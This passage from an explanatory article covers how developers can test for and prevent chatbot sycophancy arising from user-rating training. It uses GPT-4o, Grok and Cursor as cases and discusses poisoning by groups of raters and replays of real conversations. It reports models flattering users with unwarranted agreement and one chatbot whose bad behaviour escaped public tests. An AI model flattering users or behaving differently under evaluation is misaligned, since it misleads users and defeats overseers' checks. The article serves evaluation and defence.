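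xAI released Grok 4.1 anyway. The company reported that training against sycophancy had reduced it, which may be true compared with an untreated Grok 4.1, but both versions were well above the model they replaced. The thumbs button may have had nothing to do with it. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch announcement, describes using other AI models to judge style, personality and helpfulness during training. xAI (2026) later wrote, in its April model card for Grok 4.20, that it classes sycophancy as a harmful tendency and lowers the reward when an AI judge detects it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, under the company's newer name, also has a section on sycophancy.

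Small test sets can miss changes of this size. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 7% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 questions. The test also needs to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, because a chatbot that contradicts everybody would score perfectly if all agreement were penalised. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label whether each claim is valid, then count only unwarranted agreement. In their tests, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A developer whose product stores information about its users should therefore include realistic profiles in the test.

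Planted claims need a separate test. The developer can repeat the plain-question comparison suggested earlier for single rated answers, but compare the new model with an older one. The test should include free-answer questions as well as multiple choice, because the two formats gave very different results in Hillel and colleagues' poisoning experiments. OpenAI and Cursor don't mention such a test in their descriptions of their release checks.

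### Training with and without the ratings

A good test can show that a model has become worse, but not why. To find out whether the ratings are responsible, the developer can train the model twice, changing only whether the rating data is included. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this design to study AI judges, training pairs of small models with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the emphasised versions gave unwarranted agreement about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

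The choice of starting version affects what a test of the ratings can show. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, but the trouble in April 2025 seems to have come from the combination. Removing the ratings from the finished mixture would have been a better test than adding them to the old model. In the calculation with two extra signals, removing either one makes the honest answer win again.

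Developers can use the same comparison to test a suspicious group of accounts. They train one version without that group's ratings and another without the ratings of a random group of the same size, matched by subject. If only the first version changes its answers about an airline, the suspicious group probably caused the difference. If both change by similar amounts, the cause is more likely to be ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining a large chatbot several times is expensive, so most developers would have to use the reward model or a smaller chatbot, and the ratings may not affect a small model the way they affect the full-size one.

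### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed public tests partly because the tests contained nothing like the prompts that brought out its bad behaviour. A sample of real conversations is more likely to include such prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes one way to test a new model on such a sample. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this and removes identifying details. It then deletes the old model's reply from each conversation, has the new model write another, and checks the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

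OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The company recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance but made those for earlier models retrospectively. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, whereas it classed nearly all of the traditional tests as tests.

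The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It would have plenty of examples of a fault that affects 2% of users, but the grader would have to recognise the fault, and the developer would have to break the results down by type of user to see the pattern. It also replays only a single reply, so it could miss a chatbot that wears down a user's judgement over a long conversation.

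OpenAI also searches past conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to inspect and does not train on it, which avoids giving the chatbot a reason to keep people cheerful. However, this method is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, since flattered users are usually happy.

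### Blocking a release and undoing it

These checks don't help if good A/B results can override them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This is sensible but hard to apply, because experienced testers often find a new model slightly odd for harmless reasons. In April 2025, some testers of the GPT-4o update were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A tester's doubt could at least delay the release until somebody turns it into a specific test. For the GPT-4o update, a test with a few hundred prompts from users with bad plans might have been enough.

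A gradual rollout limits how many people a missed fault can reach. OpenAI took about a day to give everyone the April update, and two more to conclude it was a mistake. It has since said that some releases will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback. xAI spent two weeks moving a growing share of its traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1, and users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. That comparison would not have exposed sycophancy and may have favored it. A developer rolling out a model slowly therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as an expert's review of a random sample of the model's advice.

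Finally, the developer needs a stored version to return to, along with its system prompt and a record of which ratings went into it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a working copy. At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that takes two days to notice could have passed through nine or ten versions, so keeping only the previous one would not be enough. The developer also needs to deal with the ratings users gave the faulty version, because if a sycophantic chatbot collects likes for several days and they stay in the training data, the next version will learn from them.
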